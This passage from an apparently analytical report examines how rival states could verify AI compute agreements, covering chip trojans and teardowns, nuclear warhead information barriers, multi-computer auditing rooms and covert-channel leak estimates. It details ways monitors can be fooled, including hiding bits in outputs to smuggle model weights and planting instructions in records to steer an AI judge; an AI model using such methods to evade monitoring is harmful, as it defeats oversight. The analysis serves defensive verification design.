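Destructive methods also cannot check the board that stays in the rack. X-ray imaging could in principle check that board without harming it, but Dorschel and colleagues say that current X-ray and infrared methods either need a particle accelerator as a light source or have limited resolution. The newest chip generation in the images used by both studies is 28 nm, well behind leading AI chips. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest on 7 nm designs, in which 23 designers in four teams tried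 to leave attackers no room for a trojan. Even their best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest tested designs before manufacture, so it does not measure how often a teardown at 7 nm would succeed.

### Hardware that is easier to check

The parties can make the problem easier by choosing different hardware, such as older chips. The blue team found all 30 differences at 90, 65 and 40 nm, but age alone is not enough, because the 90 nm and 40 nm sets each contain an indistinguishable pair. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers identify and avoid such pairs, which they expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. Two parties could do this for a chip that they design themselves. Older chips are far too slow to run a large model, so they would suit only the parts that surround the AI chips.

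Open designs remove the need to obtain a secret design file. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the small processor that would monitor each AI chip in FlexHEG, so that any party could analyze it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They estimate that designing such a processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. Gloria Z points out that several projects, including OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, already publish chip designs, and that some of these are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Anyone can search an open design for a trojan inserted by the designer, but the parties would still need teardowns to check what the factory actually made.

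Petrie and Aarne also propose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The parties could audit the configuration publicly, and the chip's regular structure should make physical irregularities easier to spot. They could also choose at random among several configurations that do the same job. A factory that planted a trojan would then not know which part of the chip would handle the verdict, so it would struggle to target the trojan effectively. FPGAs are slower than dedicated chips and would not replace the rack's AI chips.

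Joint manufacture would let both sides watch the factory, hash the final design file, and check at each step that the factory is still using that file. This would help against the attacker Dorschel and colleagues describe, who may be one employee with access to the files. But observers can only check the steps they understand. Gloria Z argues that access to a manufacturer's processes only moves the need for trust to the auditor. If each party sent its own engineers, neither would have to trust the other's auditor, but those engineers would need to know the factory's methods well enough to notice a change.

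Buying hardware on the open market relies on the seller not knowing which units will go into the verifier. If representatives of both sides pick a shop at random, buy the parts together and seal them at the counter, a host would have to tamper with a large share of the parts on sale to be confident that a compromised one would end up in the verifier. This works better for ordinary components than for AI chips, which have few sellers.

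For AI chips, the parties could draw from a large shipment instead. Suppose 10,000 new chips arrive for the host's data center, and the inspecting party picks eight at random for the rack before the host has used any of them. To have an even chance that at least one of the eight is doctored, the host would have to doctor about 830 chips. If the inspecting party also dismantled 20 chips, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one of those was doctored, though the inspecting party would still have to be able to detect the change in a teardown. Neither kind of purchase helps against a maker that puts the same trojan in every chip it sells, although the maker would risk its whole business if anyone found it.

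### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Cankaya recommends that researchers put very little effort into general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. In his design, a party never trusts a digital device that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. He argues that attacks such as dopant trojans are ingenious and that there are many chips to secure, since even a device that only reads data from a fiber-optic cable needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits. Securing such processors well enough for a single country's security agencies takes years and expensive facilities, but he wants a system that the parties can deploy within weeks or months.

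He would have both sides inspect only parts that contain no logic, such as an optical splitter. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that the same light goes to two places. Inspectors can check the glass with a microscope, and it has no circuit that could hide a trojan. If a part needs destructive inspection, he wants the parties to be able to replace it at any moment, so that inspectors can take the original to a laboratory without warning. Each side would rely on its own machine for the computing.

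Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about shared chips, mainly dedicated monitoring processors. They argue that such a processor can be much easier to audit than a full AI chip because it is smaller and simpler and its speed matters less. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem for attestation in AI governance, but she thinks open designs have come further than many people realize. She also notes that components shared by parties who distrust each other, such as encryption methods, tend to become public goods.

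The evidence supports Cankaya on AI chips. No published teardown has covered a chip close to a leading AI chip in size or generation, the design files are secret, and one bad chip is enough to make the rack produce false verdicts. Random selection would still be worth doing because it is cheap and catches a host that alters only some of the units, but it cannot rule out a trojan present in every unit.

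For a small chip, the arguments are more evenly balanced. A simple processor from an older generation, with an open design and no look-alike cells, avoids most of the weaknesses that the imaging studies found. An inspecting party can also keep spare chips and images for decades, which later laboratories can examine. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues caught changes that the original analysis of the same images had missed. A supplier that fears such delayed exposure has a reason not to plant anything.

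Deterrence may not be enough when a state controls the factory, because the state could use dopants or other process changes that neither imaging study tested. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 10 to 40 person-years covers only the design, and the parties would still have to manufacture the chip, test it by attacking it, and dismantle samples. An agreement that had to start within months could not wait for that, though it could add the chip later. Cankaya's strongest evidence against even this limited plan is that, by his account, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips.

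## Did nuclear inspectors build a machine that both sides trusted?

Cankaya's historical argument concerns the information barrier, the closest thing nuclear inspectors have had to a shared AI verifier. Researchers have built prototypes since the late 1980s, but no state has used one to check a warhead under a treaty in force. How much this should worry AI negotiators depends on why no state has done so and on how closely checking a warhead resembles checking an AI model.

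### A warhead in a closed container

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly dealt with missiles and bombers. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the belief that missiles and bombers were a fair measure of a country's striking power, and partly to the difficulty of examining a warhead without learning its design. Even New START did not limit or count warheads in storage, retired warheads or short-range weapons.

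Under a treaty to destroy warheads, a host could present a dummy in a closed container and keep the real weapon. Inspectors could detect a dummy by opening the container, but if the warhead were genuine, they would see its design.

Inspectors can use radiation to examine a nuclear weapon inside a container. Every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, and each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector beside the container can count the gamma rays at each energy, producing a spectrum that shows which isotopes are present. The spectrum also depends on the amount of material and its arrangement, which nuclear states guard closely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) warns that a rival could use the spectrum to reverse engineer the weapon.

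*Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* also describes how inspectors could use seals instead of the measurement. They visit a deployment site on short notice, pick warheads at random, and seal them in tagged containers for the journey to the dismantlement plant. A state is unlikely to keep dummies on missiles it relies on, so finding a warhead on one is evidence that it is genuine. But this method depends on seals like those Johnston's team defeated, and it doesn't help with warheads already in storage.

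### From the detector to the light

An information barrier lets inspectors use the spectrum without seeing it. A typical one works as follows.

1. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. A converter measures the height of each pulse and sends the number to a computer.
3. The computer counts the pulses in each range of heights to build the spectrum.
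4. A program compares the spectrum with an agreed standard.
5. A green light comes on if the spectrum meets the standard, and a red light if it does not. The inspectors see only the light.

The definition that Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) quote covers procedures as well as equipment. The procedures matter because the barrier would be useless if an inspector could connect a recorder to the detector's cable.

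The agreed standard can be a template or a list of attributes, which are properties the object must have. The Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, checked whether the object contained at least a set mass of plutonium and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was typical of weapons. It did this by estimating the mass of every isotope that emitted gamma rays, so the computer held far more information than it displayed (Mitchell and Tolk, 2000, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*). An attribute test can't distinguish a warhead from a large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium.

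A template is a measurement of a reference warhead that the inspectors trust to be genuine, perhaps because they took it from a randomly chosen missile. The computer compares each later object with the template. Template systems can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours. But the template contains secrets about a real weapon, so the parties have to store it where the inspecting party can't read it and the host can't replace it.

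A machine that reads a model's weights and reports whether the model is on an approved list works the same way. It takes in a secret, applies an agreed test and gives a yes-or-no answer, and it raises the same two fears.

### American and Russian prototypes

The main prototypes varied most in the test they applied and the computer that ran it.

| System | Developer | Dates | Test | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
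| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory | From the late 1980s | Attributes | 16-bit, 6–25 MHz |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | Built 1999–2001, second version 2011 | Template | 32-bit, 133 MHz in the second version |
| AMS/IB | US researchers, for the Trilateral Initiative | Design overview 1999 | Six attributes | 32-bit, 25 and 66 MHz |
| UK–Norway barrier | Britain and Norway | From 2007 | Attributes | 8-bit, 16 MHz |
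| IBX | Princeton University | 2015 | Template | 32-bit, 866 MHz |
| IBX II | Princeton University | 2019 | Template | 8-bit, 1 MHz |

CIVET, short for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology, was one of the earliest attempts to build such a machine. Its designers wrote their own software instead of using a general-purpose operating system, which left less code for either side to check. They still bought commercial hardware to turn the detector's pulses into numbers, so both sides would have had to trust its manufacturer.

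The most prominent of the template designs was TRIS, described in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001). It was meant to protect the host's secrets while assuring inspectors that the results were valid. A tamper-protected box held two computers: the "red side" handled the secret spectrum, and the "black side" passed only approved messages to the display. A digital signature protected the template against substitution, and a hash let the parties check the firmware. TRIS therefore combined an enclosure with something close to attestation, on a much simpler computer than a modern server.

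Its developers later found gaps. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the first version's pulse-sorting device was outside the protected box, so an attacker could have altered the data before it reached the trusted computers. A programmable chip inside the box also held data that the software check did not cover. Later versions moved the sorting inside but did it with an FPGA, which is hard to inspect. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes another version that keeps the red and black sides.

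Sandia developed the attribute system in 1999 for START III, a proposed treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) includes a photograph of a 1999 test at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. No Russian inspector ever had to rely on the result under a treaty.

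VNIITF, a Russian weapons laboratory, also evaluated the trusted processor that the American laboratory Sandia had designed for information barriers. It then began developing its own, based partly on that experience. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a paper with a Sandia co-author, describes the Russian design. The Russians may have distrusted an American computer, or they may have wanted a design suited to their own secrecy rules. The cooperation didn't produce a single processor that both governments adopted.

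The Trilateral Initiative was a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA. American researchers built the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB) for it. Four computers collected data from several detectors, and a fifth combined the results and handled the controls. A later version used one computer running Windows XP and commercial software, with the information barrier on a separate 8-bit chip.

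That later version shows why protecting the host is easier than convincing the inspecting party. The host could examine the small chip closely and check that only an agreed result could pass through. But the chip forwarded whatever verdict the Windows computer produced, so someone who had tampered with that computer could turn the light green. Researchers proposed a third generation but never built a prototype.

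### An open design from Britain and Norway

The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop an information barrier together. A leak from the barrier would expose a British secret and spread weapons knowledge to another country.

The partners built two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, which stood in for the radioactive material in a weapon. The other measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Both used custom modules built from commercial parts, and the second processed its data on a simple 8-bit chip.

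To satisfy both sides, the partners developed the device together and published its software and circuit diagrams, so either side or any outside expert could look for hidden functions in the design. As with open chip designs, however, publication doesn't establish that the finished device matches the design. The partners chose a much simpler processor than the Trilateral Initiative's, but it was still a modern chip, and both sides had to trust its manufacturer. The project ended with prototypes, neither of which went into service under a treaty.

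### A barrier on an Apple II

Princeton's first barrier, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), used a cheap commercial circuit board and open-source software. The board's processor and circuit design were proprietary, so publishing the software did not make the whole device open to inspection. Kütt and Glaser therefore based its successor, IBX II, on an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s.

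The Apple's processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs. Its 8-micrometer features are nearly 300 times as large as those of the 28 nm chip on which Puschner's team missed three changes. Kütt and Glaser argue that such old hardware is too limited to hide much. They also think it implausible that a 1970s factory planted a trojan to defeat an inspection system designed forty years later.

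IBX II records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate. It sorts them into 12 broad energy ranges and compares the counts with the template using a chi-squared test. If Mᵢ is the count in range i for the object and Tᵢ is the count in the template, then

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

summed over the 12 ranges. A small value means that the two match, and the machine rejects any object above a threshold. The parties would negotiate the threshold because even genuine warheads of one type differ slightly with age and manufacture.

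Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak cesium-137 source to imitate a false warhead and took another 150 measurements. With the threshold set at 100, the machine clearly separated the two sets of measurements. It performed nearly the same as a modern detector system, although its program was only about 4,000 bytes.

The experiment shows that a very simple computer can do the job, but it does not show that rivals would accept one. It used small laboratory sources, not plutonium or a warhead. The 6502 is still in production, and someone could put a modern imitation inside an old case. Kütt and Glaser planned to confirm the age of the parts or use X-ray microscopy to compare the chips with the known circuit. They also considered storing the template and the software on punched cards, which people can examine more directly.

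### About 500 loose parts

Kowitt and colleagues' barrier has no computer. It has about 500 analog components, such as resistors and single transistors, each about a centimeter in size. Inspectors could X-ray or disassemble every component.

The device measures neutrons that pass through the object. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies, including those that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after each pulse, but absorbs hardly any that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds. The circuit counts neutrons in both windows, and the ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

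In tests, a foil of enriched uranium stood between the neutron source and metal plates. The ratio was 0.372 for plates of highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for plates of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. In an inspection, the host would keep the foil's thickness secret and use the same foil for the reference warhead and the object being inspected. The inspectors could then compare the two ratios without learning how much uranium either object contained.

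This design reduces both fears. Only 15 of the components handle the raw detector signal, so the host knows where a leak could start, and the inspecting party has no software or microchip to worry about between detector and display. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still substitute a malicious part at the factory or in transit. They also leave open how the parties would check the detector, the power supply and the neutron generator. They haven't tested the device on plutonium or on a dummy that has the right material in the wrong shape, and they excluded days when their neutron source was unstable from the main result.

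### The missing proof

Cankaya supports his pessimism by quoting "one review" as saying that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." His source appears to be *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research article rather than a review. It proposes protecting warhead secrets through physics rather than electronics or software, and MIT News reports that the team demonstrated the method on a simulated Soviet warhead. The difficulty of trusting electronics motivated the work, but the team did not set out to measure it.

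Others who propose alternatives to electronic barriers make similar claims. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the absence of hidden functions in an electronic barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven." *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that trusted electronic barriers have been difficult to build, and demonstrates a way to compare objects without one. These researchers have some interest in stressing the problem, but people who build electronic barriers describe it too. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (2023), a Sandia project, Brotz, Polack and colleagues accept that barriers make certification easier but authentication harder.

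Kütt and Glaser give the clearest test of success. The host must be willing to let the machine measure a secret object, and the inspecting party must have high confidence in the result, which could require direct access to the machine after the measurement. They concluded in 2019 that no system had met both conditions. Even Cankaya's exception for extremely minimal chips may be too generous, since none of the prototypes Kütt and Glaser reviewed won acceptance, however simple its processor.

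Proving that no vulnerability exists is very demanding, and the parties could settle for less. One partial method is differential fuzz testing, which feeds the same random inputs to a trusted copy and a suspect copy and compares their outputs. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies it to arms control, where the host could tamper with a system during its own certification checks. The method would probably miss a trojan that waits for a secret cue, because random inputs are unlikely to trigger it.

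The record also has a political explanation. None of the treaties that entered into force required inspectors to confirm that an object was a genuine warhead, so no government had to choose between an imperfect information barrier and no agreement. Inspectors under New START used their neutron detectors only on objects declared non-nuclear, so the readings revealed nothing about weapon design. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the equipment for the absence of warhead measurements, but it is unclear from the prototypes whether better equipment would have led to a treaty.

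The history is therefore strong evidence that nobody can prove complex electronics clean, but weaker evidence that two states would refuse a well-guarded machine if they badly wanted an agreement. Baker argues that secrecy concerns about AI inspections could shrink to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control, provided someone first develops secure and private ways to inspect AI chips. The information barrier was the nuclear version of that invention, so meeting his condition would require something that thirty years of work on a simpler problem did not produce.

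### Where the warhead comparison breaks down

The most useful lesson on protecting the host comes from information barriers. The simple, checkable parts around an AI chip could include a circuit as plain as the one Kowitt and colleagues built, with a single light as the verifier's official output.

Ensuring that the verdict is true is harder, because the nuclear solution of using a very simple computer doesn't work for AI. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is 17.5 million times as large as the IBX II program. The 6502 also has no multiply instruction, so each multiplication takes roughly 100 clock cycles. At one multiplication per weight, the Apple would need about 81 days to produce a single token (a word or part of a word), even if it had enough memory. An AI verifier needs modern chips, which have millions of times as many transistors as the 6502.

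An AI verifier's results are also harder to trust than a radiation detector's. To fool a radiation detector, a host must find materials that produce the right spectrum, and physicists can calculate how difficult that is. A host trying to fool an AI system can write whatever records it likes and privately try millions of them on its own copy. The parties could measure IBX II's error rate by repeating a few kinds of measurement, but no test set could cover everything a host might write for an AI system to read.

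Negotiators can fix a radiation test years in advance because the physics will not change. Cankaya wants the software in his checking equipment to change, so that inspectors can examine old records with new methods that a cheat could not have anticipated. Each update would reopen the question of whether either side had hidden something in the code. The need for flexibility isn't unique to AI, since Brotz and colleagues are working on a reprogrammable barrier for nuclear inspections. Kowitt and colleagues, however, give up most of that flexibility to avoid using software at all.

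New software also lets inspectors ask new questions, and a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose a warhead contains up to 8 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors may choose a new threshold for each test. If they first ask whether it contains more than 4 kilograms and then halve the remaining range each time, ten answers would give the mass to within 8 grams. Nuclear negotiators can prevent this by agreeing on one threshold beforehand. In an AI agreement, the host would have to approve every new test and limit how many the inspecting party could run on the same record.

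AI inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a job record is already a file that the host can copy exactly onto more than one computer. A warhead is a single object, and its radiation becomes data only when a detector and converter measure it, so both sides have to trust those devices. If each side supplied a computer it trusted, the two sides could check the same job record on both machines and compare the results.

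## Can the two sides avoid trusting the same computer?

In Cankaya's design, each side relies on a computer it supplied. An isolated room at the host's data center holds at least three computers, including one from the host, one from the inspecting party and one from a third party, such as a neutral state. The computers have different hardware, software and supply chains. All three receive the same data, and no report leaves the room unless they agree on it.

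If the host has cheated, it can make its own computer output "compliant", but the inspecting party's computer will output "not compliant", and the room will release nothing. If the inspecting party's computer hides a secret in its report, that report won't match the one from the host's computer, and the room will again release nothing. Neither side has to establish whether the other's chips contain a trojan, so the parties can avoid much of the dispute over which chips to trust.

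With separate computers, the two sides still need physical custody. The inspecting party's computer stands on the host's territory, where the host could open it, so the room needs guards, cameras, seals and heavy shielding. Unlike with a shared computer, each side guards a machine it had reason to trust when it arrived.

### One record's path through the room

Suppose the inspecting party wants to check one answer that the host's data center gave a customer in March.

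1. In March, the question reached a monitored server and the answer left over a network cable. A device on the cable, called a network tap, hashed the traffic in groups of packets and sent the hashes to both sides. It added no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could hide a message, so each side noted when the hashes arrived. The host recomputed them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. It also kept a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.

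2. In June, the inspecting party picks some of the March hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.

3. The host feeds in the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings it used for the job. An optical splitter gives every computer the same signal.

4. Each computer reassembles the question and answer from the packets, recomputes the hashes and checks them against the manifest.

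5. Each computer runs the declared model again on the same question, with the same settings, and compares the result with the recorded answer.

6. Each computer decides whether the job kept the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.

7. The computers compare verdicts.

8. If all of them agree, the report leaves through a device that strips out hidden signals, and a splitter copies it to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the report can simply repeat the challenged hashes. After a violation, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data without showing the data.

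The process can also stop early. If the host can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the host may have declared false settings, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers produce different results from one another, no report goes out and the parties investigate.

### Parts that both sides can inspect

Both sides have to trust the parts that move signals between the computers, so Cankaya restricts these to simple optical components without logic. A splitter divides the light in one fiber among several others. Because the copies come from the same light, the host can't easily send a clean record to one computer and a doctored one to another.

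The one-way link carries the inspecting party's choices into the room. On an ordinary link, the inspecting party's computer could send the host's secrets back along the same fiber. An optical isolator blocks light traveling in that direction, but only within a particular range of wavelengths. The sending end therefore has no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The host also attaches splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for light traveling the wrong way.

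The inspecting party's computer could send the correct bits in its outgoing report and still hide a message in the timing, brightness or color of the light. The host therefore puts its own device on the outgoing fiber. The device converts the light to electrical bits and resends them with a separate laser, at fixed or random times, which removes any hidden modulation.

That device gives the host a chance to change the report. To prevent this, another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing light back to the inspecting party's computer, which compares the copy with what it sent. But if the computer finds a difference, it can raise the alarm only through the host's device. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem for network taps, and the room appears to need one too.

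If the inspecting party's computer signed each report, the host could block a report but could not alter it without detection. The signature method would have to allow only one valid signature for each message, because otherwise the computer could hide information in its choice of signature. The signing key would need the same protection as the rack's key in the earlier design, but the inspecting party would generate it and would not depend on a chip maker to keep it secret.

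### A simple controller and a fast chip

Each party's computer has to re-run large AI models, which requires a fast, complicated chip that even its owner may not fully trust. Cankaya therefore divides the computer into a minimal controller (the "instructor"), which holds the record and compares the results, and a fast accelerator (the "executor"), which does the heavy arithmetic.

To check the March answer, the controller gives the accelerator the model, the question and the settings, then compares the accelerator's answer with the recorded one. The controller withholds the recorded answer because a trojan in the accelerator could otherwise just repeat it. Without it, the easiest way to produce a matching answer is to run the model as instructed.

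The controller's task is simple enough that engineers could build it on an FPGA and, ideally, prove mathematically that its logic is correct. This keeps the trusted computing base small, which is all the hardware and software that must work as intended for the security claim to hold. Cankaya points to an earlier research project, TrustGuard, which built a prototype checker that repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The checker needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but the design relied on one checker that everyone trusted.

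Withholding the answer is less effective when the host wrote the question, because a host that planned to cheat could encode the expected answer in the question or the declared settings for a trojan in the accelerator to decode. The host would need such a trojan in both the inspecting party's accelerator and the third party's, which is a good reason to buy them from different makers.

The method also works only where the record contains an answer to compare. When an AI system has to judge whether a conversation breaks the rules, the controller has no answer to withhold and can't check whether the accelerator's verdict is genuine. The only protection then is to compare the results from the different parties' computers.

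### Getting identical answers

Two untampered computers can give different answers because computers round numbers as they add them. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the machine adds from left to right, because each small number is rounded away. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and software, and the resulting tiny differences can occasionally change the next word of an answer.

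The parties therefore have to reproduce the original order of additions. According to Cankaya, this depends on

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the number format the host used
- the way the host divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processed together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model serves users, so the host has to log just one extra whole number per step.

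With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has written a proof of concept for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but has not optimized it for speed. He also describes Verde, a system that got identical results from several NVIDIA chips by controlling the order of operations, but this doesn't show that computers from rival makers will match. An inspecting party could avoid having to imitate the rounding by using the host's chip model as its untrusted accelerator, but both sides' computers would then contain the same chip model.

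Exact agreement also matters outside the room, because if the computers accepted answers that were only close to the recorded ones, the host could hide data in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. A data center with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They describe this as a worst case because it assumes that every chip is fully used and that the host controls all the outputs.

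### Shared flaws, wiring and power

The host can make its own computer output anything, so it can forge a report if it secretly controls the other two. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of compromising each of them. If those chances are independent, it has a 1 percent chance of compromising both. But suppose both computers also contain the same part, and there is a 5 percent chance the host knows a flaw in it that would compromise both. The host's chance then rises to about 6 percent, most of it from the shared part.

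Shared parts will be hard to avoid. Few companies make leading AI chips, and a neutral state would probably buy from one of the same makers as the rivals. Many AI systems also use the same open-source software. Cankaya acknowledges that the computers must not share too much code or be too similar in design. He cites a research prototype that ran programs across untrusted processors, but all 30 were identical copies on a single chip, so it did not test the benefit of using different designs.

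Requiring identical answers adds another difficulty, because the more exactly the parties specify the calculation, the more likely all the computers are to repeat any mistake in the specification. Each party's engineers could write their own software from the common specification, which would protect against programming errors but not against errors in the specification.

A host could also attack through the records, by writing one that exploits a bug in the inspecting party's software and makes that computer output "compliant". The same record would also have to work against the third party's computer, which is much harder if the two run independent software. This risk is also a reason for each party to keep the code that first reads the records as simple as possible.

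A splitter protects the inspecting party only if that party's computer is connected to it, and the host's shielding works only if nobody adds another cable. So the parties could install the computers using the same joint procedure they use to replace a failed part.

The host also controls the electricity. A disturbance on a shared supply could make several computers fail together, perhaps in the same way, so each computer needs its own filter and battery. Cankaya leaves open the questions of installation, power and which device should turn data, code and instructions into light before the signal splits.

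### Leaks through deliberate failures

Suppose the inspecting party's computer contains a hidden instruction to find out whether the host's army uses a particular model and, if it does, to give a wrong verdict. The computers then disagree, no report leaves, and the inspecting party learns from the missing report that the army uses the model. Stripping hidden signals from the light doesn't prevent this.

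Cankaya puts this leak at one bit per fault and suggests that the parties agree on a maximum rate, above which they become suspicious. However, the inspecting party also sees which report is missing, and that carries information too. If the room is due to issue N reports a year and the host tolerates up to K faults, the number of possible patterns is

S = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, K),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i reports out of N. A computer that can choose any of these patterns can leak log₂ S bits. The table gives the result for a room that checks 300 records a week and issues either one report for the whole week or a separate report for each record.

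| Faults allowed per year | Leak with one report a week | Leak with one report per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 bits | 14 bits |
| 4 | 18 bits | 51 bits |
| 12 | 38 bits | 138 bits |

These are upper limits, since they assume that every fault is deliberate and that the host never reacts to one. At the highest rate in the table, the computer could send a 256-bit encryption key in a little under two years. With weekly reports and four faults a year, sending it would take about 14 years, by which time the host should have replaced the key. But Cankaya warns that fewer than ten bits could matter, and even with weekly reports, four faults could send more than that in a year.

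The host would therefore like to allow almost no faults, but honest machines break down. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training run that hardware fails about once every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, three computers with eight AI chips each would have about 4.2 failures a year. The parties can hide most of these from the inspecting party by sending reports only at a fixed time each week and letting a computer repeat a failed check before then. A missing report would then mean the problem had lasted for days, which should be rare.

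A majority rule would remove more of the leak, because no single computer could block a report. But the host's and the third party's computers could then outvote the inspecting party's, so the inspecting party would have to trust the third party almost completely. Cankaya's rule that all the computers must agree seems better for rivals, despite the leak.

The host can also fake a fault by programming its computer to return a mismatched result when the verdict would be "not compliant", which makes a violation look like a malfunction. This only delays the verdict, because the parties can check the backlog after a repair.

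The parties can also limit what a computer could leak by wiping its memory after every check. Cankaya's method for wiping the host's servers could be used here. Someone fills the whole memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it, under a time limit. A computer that had kept old records would not have room for all the random data. He estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their storage drives. The method would not detect memory hidden by a trojan.

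### Would AI judges agree?

Checking whether a model is on the approved list has one right answer, so computers that haven't been tampered with should agree. Deciding whether a conversation breaks a rule, such as a ban on AI-run influence campaigns, takes judgement, so the computers may disagree if they use different AI judges.

If all three computers run the same judge, with the same weights and the same order of additions, they will give the same answer, even on borderline cases. Different hardware should not change this. But a record written to fool that judge will fool all three, so the extra computers protect against trojans and tampering but don't improve its judgement.

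If each party brings its own judge, a trick that fools one may not fool another, but the judges will sometimes disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. If two judges disagreed on one record in 1,000, a weekly sample of 300 records would have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one disagreement, which would block 13 or 14 reports a year. Neither side could tell these disagreements from deliberate faults, and a party that wanted to leak information could disguise its signals as ordinary disagreements.

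A better arrangement might be for every computer to run both sides' judges. The computers should then get the same verdict from each judge, so a mismatch between computers would still suggest a fault. Disagreement between the judges would be an ordinary result, and the parties could settle in advance how to handle it, for example by sending the disputed records for closer examination and releasing the report on the rest.

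The inspecting party's judge would still be a risk to the host, since nobody can review a model's weights for hidden behavior. The judge could flag harmless records that mention a secret topic, and the inspecting party would learn something from every flag. The parties could limit the number of flags, as they limit faults, and test the judge beforehand on records they both consider harmless.

Researchers have built AI inspectors, but for easier conditions. According to Cankaya, one demonstration used a version of the AI model Claude to tell from power, memory and temperature data whether chips were training a model or serving users. Another system, *Agentic Witnessing*, lets an AI auditor read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It relies on trusted execution environments, so both sides must still trust a chip. Cankaya considers resistance to deliberate deception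 an open problem. For example, a host might hide instructions in a record to steer the judge. He argues that the judges only need to catch enough cheating to deter it, while raising few false alarms.

### Oxford's network tap

The design by Cankaya and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, applies the same principle to the cables that leave the data center. Its gateway hashes the traffic and removes places where the host could hide messages in the packets, such as freely chosen port numbers.

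The gateway replaces those numbers with random ones, which neither side may control. Each side therefore picks a random string and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their strings, and the gateway combines them bitwise. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose randomly. Both sides watch the cleaned traffic through splitters and check that the gateway used the agreed numbers.

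Failures can leak information here too, but from the host's servers to the outside world. The host can break off an answer and blame a hardware fault, and the point at which the answer stops carries up to 13 bits. For 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day, which would carry roughly 1,200 bits a day. That is negligible for someone trying to smuggle out a model. But a leak of about 120 bits from the auditing room over a whole year could be serious, because the room's computers can choose which of the host's secrets to send.

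The inspecting party might also learn what messages contain by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. If each hash covers a single token, a table of about 200,000 entries is enough to read the answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single fast hashing chip could guess plausible text up to about seven tokens long in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over many packets.

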